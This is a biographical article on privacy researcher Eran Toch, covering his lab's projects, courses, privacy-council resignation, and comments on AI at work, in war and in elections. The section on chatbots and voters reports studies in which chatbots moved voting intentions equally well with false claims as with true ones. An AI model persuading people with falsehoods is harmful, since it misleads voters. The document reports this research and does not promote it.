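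Deceptive patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, raise a similar difficulty. An example is a bright button for accepting a subscription beside a faint link for declining it. The Israel Science Foundation funds Toch's project Deep Deceptive Patterns Detection, and IWiT Lab reports that Noam Sheena gave a seminar talk on finding these patterns in mobile apps. Software could recognize the faint link from a single screenshot, but it would have to follow several screens to detect that cancelling takes six steps when subscribing takes one. The lab has contributed to a study of tools that map how Android apps move between screens, and accurate maps could help with such cases.

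### Other funded projects

Ramot, the university's technology transfer company, lists the project on deceptive patterns as one of five active projects in *IWiT Lab for privacy engineering, usable security and privacy, and human-AI interaction*, but gives no dates for it. Toch and Birnhack run NGO Privacy, a project on privacy in non-profit organizations that lasts from 2025 to 2027. An Israeli government fund connected with class action lawsuits finances it.

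Toch is working with a larger team on Data Access with Privacy, Security, and Accountability (DAPSA), a project that runs from 2022 to 2026. His partners are Ran Gilad-Bachrach, Mahmood Sharif, Michal Feldman and Analia Schlosser, all at Tel Aviv University. Differential privacy is relevant to the project's privacy goal, but it does not by itself keep out hackers or record who used the data and why.

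The fourth project aims to make mobile apps safer by removing code they do not need. It had funding from Singapore and Israel for 2022 to 2025, so it has probably ended, although it is still on the list. The lab has also released Understudy, an open-source tool that helps people keep track of multiple projects in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The fifth project, Kosher Technologies, is about how religion affects people's use of technology. The US National Science Foundation and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation fund it through a grant that Toch shares with Adam Aviv of George Washington University and Ayalon, now on the faculty of the University of Haifa. Ramot lists no dates for this project either. Part of the work is on how users of kosher phones think about safety, privacy and community. These phones, common among ultra-Orthodox Jews, block content and services that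 religious authorities consider unsuitable. Users who chose such a phone may see the restrictions as protection, even if a privacy researcher might see them as outside control over a personal device.

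## Teaching, public service and statements on AI

Toch's teaching has moved in the same direction as his research. In the 2010s he taught Big Data Engineering most often. Since 2023 he has taught Analysis and Management of Digital Products every spring, according to the course list on his website. His graduate course on AI, Human-AI Interaction, ran in the springs of 2021, 2023 and 2026.

### Human-AI Interaction

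The Interacting with Technology Lab announced the course in March 2021. Students must know how to program and know some machine learning. The lab says the course should help people who build AI systems design better user experiences, and help user experience designers make better use of AI.

One topic is designing for uncertainty, which means deciding what a machine learning system should do when its guess may be wrong. For example, an email program might detect a possible invitation. Suppose that adding a real event to the calendar saves the user one minute, adding a false one wastes four minutes, and asking first takes six seconds. If the program is 80 percent sure, adding the event without asking saves no time on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Asking first saves 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 minutes. With these figures, the program should ask whenever its confidence is between 10 and 97.5 percent,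 and add the event without asking only above that. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, meaning that guesses made with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

The course also covers how to divide responsibility between people and AI. In a common arrangement, the system proposes and a person approves. But a reviewer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row may stop reading them, and then gets the blame when the next one is wrong. Sending people only the doubtful cases keeps them alert, but it relies on the system to identify those cases.

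Trust and explainability is a difficult topic because users can trust a system too much as well as too little. An explanation may help a loan applicant notice that the bank's model used an outdated salary, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The remaining topics are ethics and the organizational side of AI. Toch's studies of developers and product managers are relevant to the organizational side, because a careful design achieves little if the company doesn't want to build it.

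The 2021 description and a later one both give machine learning and recommendation systems as examples. The 2021 description came out 20 months before ChatGPT, and the 2026 course probably covered chatbots more.

Toch taught Data Privacy in the autumns of 2012, 2013 and 2015, and did not teach it again until 2023. Engineering Behavior first appears in his course list in autumn 2025. He taught Data Science in the Wild at Cornell Tech in spring 2019.

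### The privacy council and EU adequacy status

In March 2015 Toch joined Israel's Council for the Protection of Privacy as a representative of the public. The council operates under the country's 1981 privacy law. The justice minister appoints its members, who advise the minister, the ministry and the public. In November 2015, for example, the council recommended changes to a bill on credit data. It wanted an independent privacy officer who would report directly to the governor of the Bank of Israel, and a parliamentary committee to approve all regulations under the law. According to Toch, the council also oversees the Privacy Protection Authority, Israel's data regulator.

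In 2023 the council was warning the minister about Israel's EU adequacy status, a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. The status lets a hospital in Lyon send patient records to a software company in Tel Aviv much as it would to one in Berlin. Without it, the two would usually need a special contract and an assessment of whether Israeli law could undermine that contract.

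The Commission granted Israel this status in January 2011 and later reviewed it. The *Report on Developments in the Privacy and Personal Data Protection Regime* (2019), which Israel's Ministry of Justice prepared at the Commission's request, described changes in the country's law and the limits on public authorities' access to personal data. The Commission also considers whether a country has independent courts and an independent regulator, since privacy rights have little effect if nobody can enforce them against the state. Israel's regulator is part of the justice ministry. In October 2022 the government declared it independent, but the declaration did not change its working relationship with the ministry, according to *Israel Declares Independence of Privacy Protection Authority in Ministry of Justice*, by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande.

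Three months later the justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to limit the power of the courts. One bill would stop judges from overturning government decisions on the ground that they were extremely unreasonable. The government argued that judges had used this vague standard to overrule elected ministers, and that the plan would restore the balance between the branches of government. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority warned in CTech's *EU would view Israel "in the same category as China"* that Israel could lose its adequacy status because of the changes.

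Toch and Tomer Shadmy had already written an overview of possible obstacles in Israel's adequacy talks with the EU. In the Interacting with Technology Lab's *Interview about Israel's privacy adequacy with the E.U.*, Toch described Meta's $1.3 billion fine for storing European users' data in the United States as a warning to Israeli technology companies. Meta had relied on the kind of contract that Israeli companies would need if Israel lost its adequacy status, so those contracts were not a safe alternative.

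Toch resigned from the council in July 2023 in protest against Levin's legislation, which he considered anti-democratic, and against what he called the minister's "systematic disregard" of warnings about the adequacy status. In a message that the lab reproduced in *Media coverage of Eran's resignation from the Council*, he wrote that it was hard to leave "a position of a gatekeeper" at such a time, but he felt that Levin's actions were turning the council into a cover for fading independence.

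His online biography lists his term as ending in March 2023, which is probably a mistake, unless his appointment had formally expired by then. The Interacting with Technology Lab (2023) posted news of the resignation on 12 July. The headline in the business daily *Calcalist* also linked the resignation to the approval of the reasonableness bill, which passed its first parliamentary vote on the night of 10 July.

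Parliament passed the bill two weeks later, but the Supreme Court struck the law down on 1 January 2024. That same month the Commission renewed Israel's adequacy status. Toch told *Calcalist* that he was relieved, and that if Levin's plans had gone through, "it would be impossible to know" whether the Commission would have renewed it. The renewal is a poor test of the council's warnings because the Commission never had to judge Israel under the full plan.

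Toch also noted that the Commission expected Israel to update its privacy law. Parliament passed a major amendment in August 2024, which took effect in August 2025. In *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel*, Aridor Hershkovitz (2026) assesses the amendment and what it still does not cover.

Toch was also a founding member of Privacy Israel, a non-profit, and served on a government fund for start-ups from 2013 to 2017. He has given interviews on bills about spyware, access to security cameras and the powers of the domestic intelligence agency. During the war with Iran, he analysed missile alert data for a news report on the lack of roadside shelters for drivers.

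### AI, privacy and the workplace

In July 2023, Toch discussed AI and privacy on a Tel Aviv University podcast about what happens when Big Brother is a robot. He argued that machine learning is changing how people think about personal information and creating new privacy problems, according to the Interacting with Technology Lab's *Talking about Privacy and AI on the Tel Aviv University Podcast Series*. His location research at Carnegie Mellon, which inferred friendships from people's movements, is an early example.

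His comments on AI at work are more detailed. CTech's *Inside the struggle to control employees' AI use* covers "shadow AI", the use of public AI tools at work without the employer's approval. An employee might paste confidential code into ChatGPT to finish a task sooner. Companies can respond by building their own tool or monitoring what employees send to public ones. Some monitoring products intercept each request, check it against company policy, and block or redact sensitive material before it reaches the outside model.

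Toch doubts that either approach is enough. He says that in-house tools are "always worse" than the latest public models, which gives employees a reason to avoid them. Employees can also get around monitoring by photographing a screen and sending the picture to a chatbot at home. He adds that people who know they are being watched conform but become less creative, and that employees need some privacy from their bosses. He would rather employers discuss the risks with employees and trust them to make decisions, while also using technical protections.

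"Always worse" is too strong, because a company can also license a leading model under a contract that restricts the supplier's use of its data. Filters may still catch careless employees even if determined ones can evade them, and Toch accepts that such tools have some value. His argument is strongest against employers who expect software alone to solve the problem.

### The war and the AI ethics community

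In November 2023 nearly 200 AI researchers and others signed an open letter condemning Israel's violence against Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and the use of AI in warfare. They called for an end to technology support and defence contracts for the Israeli government and military. The letter did not mention the Israeli hostages in Gaza or condemn the Hamas attack of 7 October. Goldman (2023) interviewed Toch and several other Israeli and Jewish researchers about the letter for *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war*.

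Toch said the letter made Israelis who are critical of AI "feel very alone". He said many of them work for human rights, including digital rights, for both Palestinians and Israelis, and find that hard without allies abroad. He also said he had experienced discrimination in professional circles, with reviewers treating Israelis' papers like an argument on social media. He was particularly concerned about an idea he saw in several anti-Israel letters, that Israel is the centre of inhuman AI technology that is first used on Palestinians and then on others. He called this a conspiracy theory that repeats old antisemitic tropes, and said Israeli technology is no different from technology made in Silicon Valley or London.

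The passages Goldman quotes from this letter do not go that far. They criticize how Israel uses AI, and pointing out that other countries make similar technology does not answer that criticism. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University addressed it more directly, arguing that AI helps the army hit military targets rather than random ones and has probably saved many Palestinian lives. Talia Ringer, an Israeli-American computer scientist, did not find the letter "too objectionable" overall but disliked its "vaguely conspiratorial undertones".

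Toch later lectured on AI in warfare at Cornell Tech (2024), and the *Washington Post* interviewed him for *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war* (2026).

In May 2024 a Tel Aviv radio station interviewed Toch about "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", an article in *Science* by AI researchers and other writers. *A radio interview at 102FM*, from the Interacting with Technology Lab, gives the topic but not his views. Toch has no known public statements on loss of control, alignment or catastrophic risk.

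### Chatbots, voters and democracy

In December 2025 the newspaper *Haaretz* asked Toch about new research on chatbots and voters, probably the studies published that month in *Nature* and *Science* and described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In the *Nature* experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that promoted one of two candidates, and measured how their opinions and voting intentions changed. The chatbots moved voters in three countries toward the candidate they had liked less, and those that offered many facts were the most persuasive.

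Toch found it encouraging that people respond to facts, according to the Interacting with Technology Lab's *Commenting about AI and Political Persuasion*. But he warned that chatbots make more errors when pushed to supply more facts, and that training on political debate, which already mixes fact and misinformation, may make this worse. His first point is too hopeful, because Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. People may therefore respond to anything that looks like evidence.

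He also said that small shifts in opinion can affect elections. If one voter in ten talks with such a chatbot and 3 percent of them switch from one candidate to the other, 0.3 percent of all votes switch and the gap between the two candidates moves by 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, though rival campaigns could also use chatbots and cancel out part of the effect.

Toch wants governments to require transparency about AI-generated political content. That would help journalists and opponents check what a campaign's chatbot tells people, but voters who know that a campaign runs the chatbot may still find it persuasive.

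A month after the interview, Toch gave a talk titled "It's a good thing that your crazy uncle is all over the networks" at a Tel Aviv conference on Israeli democracy, according to the Interacting with Technology Lab's *Panel at the First Liberal Congress*. In his notes for the talk, he objects to the claim that social networks or AI may "destroy democracy". He argues that social networks have drawn in people whom traditional media failed to reach, and that AI mostly helps people who already hold an opinion but struggle to express it. He accepts that some people exploit the technology, for example with bot networks. But he thinks that disinformation gets too much attention compared with unequal access to technology, and that citizens have always had to learn to live with lies.

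He was more worried about mass data collection, which he thinks gives organizations control over people when they combine it with AI. His first example was Elector, an app that Likud and other Israeli parties use on election day. Party representatives at polling stations type in voters' identity numbers as they arrive. Toch argued that people who see this may change their behaviour even if nobody follows up. Because the ballot is secret, this is more likely to affect whether people vote than whom they vote for.

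The other example was kosher phones, restricted phones that his research group also studies. Toch said that 1.2 million Israelis live in a "virtual prison" because they cannot keep their number if they switch to an ordinary phone. A previous communications minister had tried to change this, but the current government dropped the plan. "Virtual prison" does not fit users who chose the restrictions. Letting people keep their number would not harm those users and would help those who want to switch, though community pressure could still stop some of them.
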